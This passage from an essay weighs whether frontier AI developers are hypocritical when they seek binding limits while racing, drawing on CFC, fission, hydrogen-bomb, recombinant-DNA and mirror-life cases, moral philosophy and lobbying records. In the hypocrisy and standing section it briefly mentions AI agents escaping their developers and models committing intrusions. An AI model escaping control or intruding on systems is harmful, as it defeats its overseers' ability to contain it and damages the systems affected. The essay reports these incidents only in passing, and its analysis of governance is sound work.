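In the mid-1970s, the American company DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity for making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974, two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment, but it did not say who would judge the research. According to Smith (1998), it led the industry's opposition to further controls until 1986.

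Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, trace DuPont's change of position to several causes. British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and DuPont's officials came to expect strict American rules. In 1986 two of the company's own scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. That September, DuPont came out in favor of international limits.

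An international rule would also bind DuPont's European rivals. After the United States alone banned most CFC spray cans in the 1970s, American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market, while European companies kept selling.

DuPont also had a commercial interest in the change. CFCs were no longer very profitable, and the company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Customers would not pay that while they could still buy CFCs. DuPont later planned to meet up to 40 percent of future CFC demand with one family of substitutes. If it sold 40 percent of the old volume at five times the old price, its revenue would double.

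Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve CFC production. DuPont kept selling CFCs and resisted faster action. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by Greenpeace, quotes the company telling Congress that year that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation." NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* records that in February 1988 three senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, and that in March its chairman refused. Three weeks later, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop production. "A late conversion is better than no conversion at all," an environmental lawyer told the Los Angeles Times in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000.

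Falkner (2005) calls the 1987 treaty a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution, but finds that businesses later played a key role in strengthening it, so a weak first rule can lead to a stronger one.

DuPont's support helped even though its motives were mixed. But the case is weak evidence of whether a company would support a limit it expected to lose money on. Even DuPont gained less than it had hoped, partly because a company that asks for rules cannot control which ones it gets. Congress taxed its windfall profits and restricted some of the substitutes, and electronics manufacturers switched to cleaning methods that didn't need its products.

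### Facebook in 2019

In a March 2019 article for the *Washington Post*, Mark Zuckerberg called on governments to make new internet rules on harmful content, election advertising, privacy and the transfer of personal data between services. His company, Facebook (now Meta), went on competing as before.

Little regulation followed Zuckerberg's article in the United States. Five years later, Congress had still not passed a general privacy law, partly because members disagreed about whether it should override state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue. The European Union adopted broad rules for online platforms in 2022, but it had been regulating privacy long before the article.

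Congress's deadlock shows how little a company risks by endorsing regulation in general. Zuckerberg named four subjects for regulation, but legislators were stuck on details that his article did not settle. He may still have been sincere, since Congress might have deadlocked whatever he did.

### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard feared that a nuclear chain reaction would make very powerful bombs possible and that Nazi Germany would build them. In February 1939, soon after scientists discovered that uranium atoms can split, he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he wanted physicists in Britain, France and the United States to discuss their results privately if the danger proved real.

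Weart reconstructs the plan in *Scientists with a secret*. Szilard and his colleagues at Columbia University proposed that research continue but that journals delay printing the results. Laboratories would still submit papers, so that each discovery had a date and an author, and cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, disliked secrecy but agreed to go along with the majority. Two prominent British physicists and a competing group in Washington promised to cooperate, so mainly the French had yet to agree.

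Joliot-Curie's team refused in April, for several reasons.

- He believed in open science.
- The team expected somebody else to publish first, and losing the credit could cost them money for their work on nuclear power.
- They doubted that private papers could be kept from Germany and the Soviet Union.
- A mistaken news report had led them to think that Americans had already announced the main result.

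Szilard had also presented the plan badly. His first letter promised a telegram if the Americans decided on secrecy, but none came for weeks. Two days after that letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission research without mentioning secrecy. Weart thinks the French might have found the proposal more plausible if it had come from Fermi or another leading scientist. An AI company could make the same mistake if its policy staff proposed a pause while its research chief told rivals about the next model.

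Nearly every other laboratory involved had accepted a plan to withhold their results, but the French team refused, and the plan failed. The French published their estimate of how many neutrons each split atom releases, and physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

The second attempt went better. By June 1940, with France collapsing, the physicist Gregory Breit had persuaded American journals, without government involvement, to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. The committee planned to publish withheld papers later with their original dates so nobody would lose credit. Columbia had already persuaded Fermi to hold back a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor. German scientists got that measurement wrong and abandoned carbon, which may have slowed them considerably.

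Breit's committee solved two problems that had troubled the French by protecting priority and acting as a common referee. But it only had to manage laboratories in one country, where most scientists feared the same enemy. The physicists were also keeping secrets from Germany rather than slowing their own work, and the United States went on to build the bomb. The closest AI parallel is an agreement not to publish methods that speed up AI research. Such an agreement could slow the spread of those methods without slowing the companies that already have them.

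### A pledge not to build the hydrogen bomb

Fermi proposed an international pledge ten years after he resisted Szilard's plan. The Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether the United States should make an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949) advised against it.

The eight members at the meeting disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six wanted an unqualified commitment never to build the weapon. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the president to call the program wrong on ethical grounds and invite other countries to join "a solemn pledge" not to build it. The committee's summary describes the minority's commitment as conditional on the Soviet response. People now disagree in a similar way about whether an AI developer should stop alone or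 offer a mutual limit.

Fermi and Rabi thought the pledge could work even without inspectors. The committee had found that nobody could be confident in a design without testing it, and Fermi and Rabi expected American instruments to detect a test. If another country built the weapon anyway, the United States could retaliate with its atomic bombs, so it would lose little by holding back first. The committee was not proposing to leave the arms race, and in the same report it recommended work toward producing more material for atomic bombs and a greater effort to develop them for battlefield use.

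In January 1950, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to proceed, and the United States never made the offer. It tested a thermonuclear device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb with thermonuclear fuel in 1953. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, an article from the 1970s based on the declassified report, concludes that the committee's opposition was basically correct.

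Nobody knows whether Stalin would have accepted the pledge or kept it, and the failure of the Baruch Plan gives some reason for doubt. But the US government rejected the proposal without ever putting it to him. AI developers run the same risk with any offer to China, since only their government can make it and it may refuse. Unlike Fermi and Rabi, who could only advise, a company can at least limit its own work.

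### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and about inserting genes from viruses that infect animals. The request covered only these experiments, and several of the signers had pioneered the field.

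Scientists apparently kept to the moratorium. In February 1975, about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with graded precautions, under which riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. ORF Middle East notes that the Asilomar meeting influenced both the guidelines and the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide.

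The pause was easier to keep because it was narrow and lasted only seven months. The NIH could also enforce its guidelines by withdrawing grants. The guidelines did not bind companies that used no federal money, but the industry barely existed in 1974. Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, was founded in 1976. Researchers in this case used a short pause to prepare a rule, but that does not show that companies with products and investors would do the same.

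### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed or right-handed form, and life almost always uses just one of the two. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognize it, so it could spread with little to stop it.

In December 2024, 38 experts warned against creating mirror bacteria. Chemistry World's *Pause work on 'mirror life', recommends panel of international experts* reports that they expected the benefits to be limited and thought a viable mirror microbe was at least a decade away. Some of them had worked toward one. Adamala and Glass, in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, write that they began developing a mirror cell around 2018 and now want such work to stop unless compelling evidence shows that the risks are acceptable. They could give up this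 project and still pursue their main interest, building synthetic cells from ordinary molecules.

*Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that the scientists behind the warning believe nobody is now trying to create mirror bacteria. ECOticias reports that nearly 100 experts signed a further statement in February 2025, and that a UNESCO committee recommended a global moratorium. Researchers suggested in Carnegie Endowment (2025) that voluntary commitments by scientists and funders could lead to government action.

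The first such action in the United States came on July 20, 2026, when the White House approved a policy described in ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It prohibits federal funding for several kinds of dangerous research, including the creation of mirror organisms. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, cautions that the policy does not ban all privately funded work. The scientists' warning may explain why the policy covers mirror organisms, but the policy mainly concerns research that makes existing pathogens more dangerous, and it came out of a broader executive order.

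Scientists still disagree about how far the limits should go. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in Hangzhou who works on mirror-image molecules, supports caution but doubts that anyone could build a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* favors screening orders for synthetic DNA while allowing useful mirror molecules, which may serve as longer-lasting drugs.

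Mirror life is the clearest of these cases of scientists abandoning their own dangerous work. They also gave up less than the scientists in the other cases, because no product existed and they did not expect much benefit from one.

### Which features AI shares

The entries in this table are rough judgments, and the last row describes AI in late 2026.

| Case | Rivals | Substitutes | Visibility of cheating | State interest | Profit at stake |
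|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potteries | Many employers | Machines for some tasks | Fairly high, with inspectors | Mostly in protecting children | Cheap labor |
| DuPont | Fewer than six major producers | Yes, at higher prices | Fairly high, since the industry reported production | The United States wanted rules that also bound Europe | Low on CFCs, higher on substitutes |
| Facebook | A few large platforms | Few for targeted advertising | Low without access to company systems | Divided | Very high |
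| Fission | A few laboratories | Private exchange of papers | High for publication, low for research | Weak at first, then intense | Credit, funding and future nuclear power |
| Hydrogen bomb | Two governments | Atomic bombs | High for tests, low for design work | Intense | Minor |
| Recombinant DNA | Many laboratories | Safer experiments | Moderate, through grants and publication | Modest | Little at the time |
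| Mirror life | Very few research groups | Ordinary synthetic cells and mirror molecules | Uncertain | Little so far | Little |
| Frontier AI | Five large American companies, plus Chinese ones | Existing or narrower models, which are less capable | Low for outsiders, higher for evaluators | Intense | Very high |

AI development has a few large producers, like the CFC industry, and attracts intense interest from governments, like nuclear weapons. Its profits are more like Facebook's than those of any of the scientific fields.

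Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* attributes the success of the mirror-life moratorium to five conditions and argues that AI meets none of them. Scientists agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, no commercial money had been invested, the community was small, no government had staked its competitive position on the technology, and the pioneers were willing to stop. The argument is convincing about money and governments but less so about the other three conditions. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading companies, and the heads of several of them now say that AI is moving too fast, though they have not stopped.

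The five conditions also concern a voluntary halt. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* similarly observes that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. But the potteries and DuPont had a lot of money at stake, and both got binding rules. That is a reason for an AI company to put more effort into seeking legislation than a private pact.

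State interest seems to matter most. Binding rules or funding limits followed where governments wanted them or had little reason to object, while the hydrogen bomb pledge failed because the US government wanted the weapon. But seven cases are too few to separate the effects of five features that often occur together. The hydrogen bomb decision, for example, involved both a strong government interest and a frightening rival, so it doesn't show which of them an AI proposal would have to overcome.

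Most obviously, AI lacks a profitable substitute. Maxwell and Briscoe recommend that regulators look for companies that would gain from a rule and recruit them as allies. A law requiring strong safeguards might create such companies, since the developer with the best safeguards could sell models that its rivals were not yet allowed to release. It would be harder to recruit developers to support a limit on capability itself, because every developer would have to give up the product it most wants to build.

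Even the quickest of these successes was slow by the standards of AI. Parliament regulated the potteries about a year after the commission's first report, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year after DuPont changed sides. The DNA guidelines came 23 months after Berg's letter, enough time for the lead in AI to change many times. Berg and his colleagues postponed the experiments that worried them most during the most uncertain part of that interval, whereas the pottery owners kept children working 11 hours a day while they waited for Parliament.

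## Judging whether calling for rules while racing is hypocritical

Frontier developers keep training more capable models while they ask for limits. Their critics call this hypocrisy, a word that covers at least four accusations.

- **Inconsistency:** the company does what it wants a rule to forbid.
- **Insincerity:** the company does not really want the rule, and may be working against it.
- **Self-serving design:** the company wants a rule mainly because it would burden rivals.
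- **Lost standing:** the company has no right to criticize others for racing, even if its proposal is a good one.

A company can be guilty of one of these and innocent of the rest.

### Hockey players who wanted a helmet rule

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) starts with Teddy Green, a Boston player who suffered a brain injury when a hockey stick hit him. *Newsweek* asked why professionals still played without helmets. Some were vain or feared ridicule, and many thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player admitted that going without a helmet was foolish, but said he went without because the others did. "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them," he added. According to the Taipei Times (2005), players almost always favored a helmet rule when they voted in secret.

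These players were consistent, because their view about the best rule for everyone was separate from their view about what to do without it. The secret ballots also suggest that they were sincere, since a secret vote could not improve anyone's reputation. The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for new players in 1979.

A developer that races while asking for a limit on everyone can give the same defense against the charge of inconsistency. Its sincerity is harder to prove because it makes its appeals in public. What it tells legislators in private and which campaigns its leaders pay for are the closest equivalents to a secret ballot.

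Green's teammate Don Awrey, by contrast, vowed to start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling remarks that television viewers could see he had not. Like Awrey's vow, Anthropic's old promise never to train a model without guaranteed safeguards did not depend on what others did. When the company openly withdrew the promise, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). That may be true, but if so, it was also true when the company made the promise.

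The comparison with hockey also makes racing developers look better than they should in one respect, because they put other people at risk, whereas a player without a helmet mostly endangers himself.

### Cohen's rich egalitarians

In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2000) examines the excuses that rich people who believe in equality give for staying rich. These include the claims that private giving makes little difference, that enforcing justice is the state's job, that giving cannot remove inequalities of power, and that it would be too heavy a psychological burden. According to a summary of his lectures in the Gifford Archives, followers of Rawls would reply that individuals meet the demands of justice together, through their government, and may then be as self-seeking as they like within fair rules.

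Cohen did not think such excuses settle the matter in favor of the rich. A rich egalitarian who gives away $10,000 helps somebody, whatever other rich people do. The hockey player has a better excuse, because he fears being at a disadvantage against opponents who have not changed their behavior.

An AI developer that slows down alone may just hand the lead to a rival. But one that lets in outside evaluators, reports its incidents, or pays for safety research that anyone can use does some good even if no other developer follows. If it doesn't do these things and blames the lack of a law, the charge of inconsistency is fair.

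The "drop in the ocean" excuse is also too broad. One citizen's campaigning rarely changes a law, so the excuse would release people from the duty to help create just institutions, which Rawls himself insists on.

### Who may blame whom

Fritz and Miller, in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, describe Jeff and Kate, who both cheat on the entrance exam for law school. When Jeff reproaches Kate, she asks who he is to blame her. They call a person a hypocrite about a fault if he is guilty of it and is disposed to blame others for it but not himself, with no good reason for the difference. Jeff would not be a hypocrite if he blamed himself just as much. A woman who once made a rude remark and forgot it is not a hypocrite either, if she would blame herself when reminded.

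Fritz and Miller argue that hypocrites forfeit the right to blame. In their view, people have that right because they are morally equal, and someone who makes an unjustified exception of himself rejects that equality. R. Jay Wallace gives a related explanation, that hypocrites protect themselves from criticism while exposing others to it. Macalester Bell objects that people who blame others in petty or arrogant ways keep the right to blame. Fritz and Miller answer that hypocrisy differs from these faults because it rejects equality. This distinguishes hypocrisy from pettiness, but arrogant people arguably reject equality too, so more critics may lose the right to blame under this argument than Fritz and Miller intend.

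A developer would lose its standing on this account if it called the escape of a rival's agents reckless but the escape of its own agents a useful lesson. Amodei mostly avoided this double standard in September by treating the Hugging Face attack as a problem for the whole industry, and Anthropic disclosed its own models' intrusions.

Some current and former employees go further and blame their own companies. Axios quotes Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, as saying of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Hubinger believes Anthropic is trying its best, but wrote that it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

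Losing the standing to blame rivals matters less than it seems, because a company can ask for a law without blaming anyone. A company without that standing could still draft a good bill, and legislators should judge the bill on its merits.

### A permission that can lapse

In 1983, the Catholic bishops of the United States considered whether a country could rightly keep nuclear weapons while saying it wanted to be rid of them. Their letter, *The Challenge of Peace*, gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance." They followed Pope John Paul II, who had said a year earlier that deterrence could be acceptable as a step toward progressive disarmament but not as an end in itself. The bishops allowed enough weapons to deter an attack, rejected the pursuit of superiority, and wanted the government to judge every new weapon by whether it made disarmament more or less likely.

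The Vatican gradually withdrew this tolerance. Its representative told a United Nations conference in 2005 that the Vatican had never accepted deterrence as a permanent measure, and that deterrence was driving the development of new weapons. In 2017, Pope Francis condemned the "very possession" of nuclear weapons, and in Hiroshima two years later he called possessing them immoral. He gave other reasons, including the risk of accidental detonation, so the failure to disarm does not fully explain the change.

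A similar permission for AI developers would let a company go on competing under three conditions.

1. It stays close enough to the frontier to have influence but does not try to build the largest possible lead.
2. Before each major step, it asks whether the step makes a shared limit more or less likely.
3. It works for that limit in ways that could plausibly succeed.

A developer loses this permission when it treats the third condition as a formality. It may be doing so if it repeats its warning every year without finding a sponsor for a bill, or if it never gives up a clause to win an ally. Thirty-four years passed between the bishops' letter and Francis's condemnation, which is far too long for AI. A developer could instead ask outsiders to review its efforts every six months and publish their conclusions.

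The permission should also be narrower than the one the bishops gave. A country's nuclear weapons are at least supposed to stop other countries from using theirs. Racing does nothing to stop a rival developer from causing an accident, and it may make one more likely.

### Why listeners dislike hypocrites

Jillian Jordan and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, tested the idea that people dislike hypocrites for sending a false signal. In one of their five online studies, 619 people read stories about misconduct, such as an athlete taking banned drugs or a student cheating on an exam. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the misconduct, but only when they did not know how that character behaved. Another study found that condemning a fault was more convincing evidence of good conduct than claiming to behave well.

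Participants judged hypocrites more harshly than people who lied outright about their own conduct. But they did not think badly of "honest hypocrites," who condemned something and admitted to doing it themselves. Admitting to an unrelated fault did not make participants judge hypocrites less harshly.

The last result means that a developer has to admit specifically to racing. OpenAI's reports on its escaped agents are valuable, but they are admissions about security. Amodei's concession that being ahead speeds up the whole field is closer to the admission required. However, the studies used short stories about individuals and measured what people think of hypocrites, which does not settle whether the hypocrites did wrong.

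Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber (2016) studied whether people take advice from experts who do not follow it. In two large online surveys, Americans read about a climate researcher who recommended saving energy and whose own energy use varied between descriptions. A large carbon footprint made the researcher less credible and readers less willing to cut their own energy use. In a 2019 follow-up, the researcher's footprint also affected support for the policies the researcher advocated. Researchers who had reduced their footprints, however, regained much of their credibility.

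A developer therefore has a practical reason to restrain itself even where consistency does not require it. If a conspicuous product launch makes voters doubt the developer's warnings, it makes the law less likely. Voters are otherwise receptive, since two-thirds of them said in NBC's November exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

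### What the companies spend in Washington

Five tests can help separate sincere developers from insincere ones: whether they back specific bills, whether they oppose amendments that would weaken those bills, whether they and their leaders fund political groups that want the same things, whether they accept the rules that would hurt them most, and whether they avoid accelerating more than competition requires.

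Lobbying totals show only how much effort a company makes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying, OpenAI $2.22 million and Google about $6.5 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. From July to September, Anthropic spent another $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in those three months, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

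Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months was $33.24 billion, according to Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari*. The $5.64 million it spent on federal lobbying in that time was about 17 cents per $1,000 of revenue, so cost can hardly be what stops it from doing more.

The filings also list the subjects each company lobbied on. OpenAI's included safety oversight, cybersecurity evaluations of frontier models and antitrust protection for companies that share information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Anthropic's included export controls, children's online safety and the electricity costs of data centers. But Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that listing a subject does not show whether a company supported or opposed a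 particular clause.

### What their leaders spend on elections

Election spending is more revealing because the two main AI networks want different things. Leading the Future favors light federal regulation, while Public First favors stricter rules. They disagree most about whether a national law should override state laws, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

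*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave Leading the Future $25 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that none of it go toward elections. That condition may matter less than it appears to, because a gift for a group's other work can free up money for campaigns.

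The networks opposed each other most directly over Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost the primary in June. Over the whole election, Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and won at least 41 of 48 races, many of them in safe seats. These two networks' spending does not fit the complaint by Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, quoted in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation."

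Brockman's gifts are hard to reconcile with the proposal for limits on superintelligence that he and Altman signed in November. He gave his own money, not OpenAI's, but anyone who counts Amodei's donation in Anthropic's favor has to count Brockman's against OpenAI. He may have changed his mind. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, citing the *New York Times*, reports that he backed out of giving another $25 million in September. A public statement about which bills he now wants the network to support would be better evidence of a change.

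Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, far more than both networks combined. His spending was too broad to reveal much about his views on AI rules.

### Positions on bills

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that Anthropic supported transparency laws in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). He had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a stricter 2024 California bill, because he feared that early legislation would miss the real risks. He says that under Anthropic's own safety policy, requirements that turn out to matter little can take up nearly all of the compliance work. This reason for caution is plausible, but it is also convenient for a company that the bill would have covered.

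In 2025, Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, which the Senate then rejected 99 to 1. But the draft bill that Anthropic promoted in Congress in October 2026 would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. According to Tech Trenches, critics said this would undo parts of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. After the draft leaked, one of the company's policy leads promised to revise that language. The correction deserves less credit than one made before the leak would have.

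OpenAI's record is weaker. According to Exame, it proposed regulatory relief in March 2025 in return for cooperation with the government. Bores accuses it of trying to weaken or defeat bills in several states, including Massachusetts, that would require outside audits. OpenAI told Axios that it was working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, such as a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. That does not answer Bores's accusation, since a company can improve its own practices while opposing a law. OpenAI should say which clauses it objected to and what it would have accepted instead.

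Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, while Musk supported it. In 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta and others were urging the Senate to pass the ban on state laws. That summer, the European Union asked developers to sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta also set up its own political committees to support state candidates friendly to the industry.

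The entries below are rough judgments.

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backs specific bills | Yes on transparency, but its speed limit has no sponsor yet | Offers proposals more than bills | Proposed a standards body | No | Musk backed SB 1047 |
| Opposes weakening | Mixed, because of its October draft | Poor, if Bores is right | Poor | Poor | Little on record |
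| Funds consistent groups | Mostly | No, if its president's gifts count | Little on record | Yes, but against regulation | Unclear |
| Accepts costly rules | Yes, if it keeps supporting a waiting period while it leads | In principle, without numbers | Signed the European code | Refused the code | Signed one chapter |
| Avoids extra speed | Delayed one run, but roughly doubled its pace in a year | Paused mainly after incidents | Launched four Gemini 4 models in weeks | Delayed one launch | Used vast computing power for Grok 4 |

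Meta does badly on most of these tests, but it is less open to the charge of hypocrisy than OpenAI because Zuckerberg has not claimed that the industry needs to slow down. Judging companies only on hypocrisy would therefore favor those that promise least. Meta's conduct raises the separate question of whether the company is failing to accept fair limits that others have proposed.

### Regulatory capture

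David Sacks has accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda" meant to slow its rivals, a description the company rejects. Tech Trenches shares his worry that large laboratories can afford compliance more easily than small ones.

The argument is sound for fixed costs. Suppose compliance costs every covered company $50 million a year. Anthropic would spend about 0.07 percent of its revenue on compliance if it kept bringing in $17 billion a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, while a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 10 percent. Anthropic's proposed thresholds would exempt most small companies, but not one that had just crossed them.

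A waiting period hurts the leading company most, so the accusation of regulatory capture is weaker against it than against rules that impose fixed costs. Anthropic could answer the accusation about fixed costs by supporting fees that rise with revenue, so that the largest developers pay for testing the smaller ones. If it refused, its critics would have better evidence of capture than they have now.

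Another clue is whether the company wants federal law to preempt stricter state rules. A company trying to capture its regulator would probably prefer a single federal law it had helped write, with no stricter rules in the states. Anthropic's October draft leaned toward preemption, while Amodei's November principles would let states go further. Once a bill has a sponsor, the text the company supports will show which position it meant.

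The Internet Governance Project, which opposes a pause, suggests an easier test. The group says it looks forward to an invitation if Anthropic is sincere about the conversations it promised in June. Whether Anthropic invites such critics matters because consulting only people who already agree with it would just gather endorsements.

### The timing of the share listing

Anthropic called for a pause mechanism on June 4, three days after confidentially filing to sell shares. Amodei's first essay on pacing came ten days before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and his second came eleven days after the shares began trading. Tech Trenches sees a pattern of warnings that coincide with launches and fundraising, though it concedes it cannot prove anyone planned the timing.

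The pattern is weak evidence of planning because some coincidence is likely in a company this busy. If Anthropic has eight evenly spaced launches or financing events a year, about half the days in the year fall within eleven days of one. Three essays published at random would then all fall on such days about 13 percent of the time. With twelve events a year, they would do so about 43 percent of the time.

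Tech Trenches traces Amodei's warnings back to GPT-2, which he helped build at OpenAI, and to his 2023 Senate testimony. It treats this history as an unchanging sales pitch, but someone who had believed the warnings for seven years would also tend to repeat them.

Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. The warning appeared in its prospectus, which has more than 90 pages on risks. Because a false prospectus carries legal risk, such warnings are better evidence of sincerity than an essay.

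The same prospectus gives a more serious reason for doubt. Anthropic has signed purchase and lease contracts worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power and related infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The payments fall due over time, and Anthropic can use the computing power to serve customers as well as to train models. But with such commitments it needs to keep growing very fast, and a long pause would be much harder to afford than the six weeks it has offered so far.

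## What remains of the duty when agreement looks unattainable

A company that could hardly afford a long pause has a motive to believe that its rivals would never agree to one. The belief may still be correct, in which case the company needs to know how much of its duty to seek mutual restraint remains.

### Hobbes on seeking peace

Thomas Hobbes dealt with a harsher version of this problem in *Leviathan* (1651). He imagined people living without government, each free to do whatever seemed necessary to stay alive, and worked out what reason would require of them.

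1. Everyone ought to seek peace "as far as he has hope of obtaining it." Someone who cannot obtain peace may use all the advantages of war.
2. A person must be willing, "when others are so too," to lay down the right to everything and keep only as much liberty as he would allow them. If the others will not do the same, he need not make himself their prey.
3. These laws always oblige people to want peace. They oblige people to act on them only when it is safe to do so.

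The first two laws come from chapter 14 and the third point from chapter 15. A developer could cite the first law as permission to race, but under the third point it would still have to want the race to end. A developer that really wanted this would watch for the moment when holding back became safe, and would take steps toward it that required little sacrifice. Hobbes gives an example of such a step in another of his laws, which grants safe passage to anyone who mediates peace, even while the fighting continues.

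Much depends on what "hope" means. In chapter 6, Hobbes defines it as a desire for something with the opinion that one will get it, and despair as the same desire without that opinion. He doesn't specify how likely success must be, and he leaves each person to judge. A developer that despairs easily would therefore escape the duty, so outsiders need a way to tell whether its despair is justified.

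### Impossible, unlikely and never proposed

An agreement is impossible if nobody could bring it about however hard they tried. A treaty between the United States and China that took effect next week would be impossible. A treaty that depended on detecting every small training run would also be impossible with today's methods. The same agreement may become possible later or in a weaker form.

The parties could make other agreements but probably won't. The philosopher David Estlund imagines a man who dumps his garbage by the roadside and pleads that he cannot bring himself to stop. Estlund denies that this releases the man from the requirement to stop. A developer makes a similar plea when it says an agreement is hopeless because companies like itself will never accept one.

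An agreement can also be unlikely mainly because nobody proposes it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that anyone will make a serious offer, and a 20 percent chance that the others will accept if someone does. A forecaster would correctly put the chance of agreement at 2 percent, but the relevant figure for a company deciding whether to make the offer is 20 percent. If every company stays silent because of the 2 percent forecast, the forecast becomes partly self-fulfilling.

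### Whether "ought implies can" ends the duty

Philosophers often hold that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, a principle they call "ought implies can" and associate with Kant. No single developer can produce a treaty, so it seems to follow that no developer has a duty to produce one.

That conclusion is right, but a company still has a duty to seek an agreement, because it can propose terms whether or not anyone accepts them. Similarly, a debtor who cannot pay this month should tell the lender, save what she can and avoid making herself poorer, so that she can pay when her circumstances improve. Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility* (2012), call such duties dynamic, because they require people to expand what they will be able to do later.

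For a developer, the remaining duty has three parts.

- **Prepare.** The company pays for research on verification and keeps a draft agreement ready, since an accident could make governments willing to act within days.
- **Ask again.** It sets dates for repeating the offer, and repeats it sooner after an election, a summit or a serious incident.
- **Avoid making agreement harder.** It doesn't lobby against talks or claim without evidence that its rivals will never stop. When it signs new contracts for computing power, it could seek terms that let it postpone payments if a law slows training.

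The third part is difficult for Anthropic. In its policy paper on 2028, Anthropic urges America and its allies not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up, and Amodei's latest essay backs three bills on chips, according to thezvi. Export controls could make China more willing to bargain, or they could convince Beijing that the talks are a trick.

If no agreement were ever possible in any form, preparing for one would be a waste, and the company should spend the money on reducing the danger in other ways. Valentini's shopkeeper has a good excuse not to make sacrifices for a reform that is virtually certain to fail. But he would have to give up a good deal for the reform, while most of the steps above are cheap for a company of Anthropic's size.

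### Negotiating in good faith

International law already contains a duty to keep seeking an agreement that looks unattainable. Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, commits each party "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.

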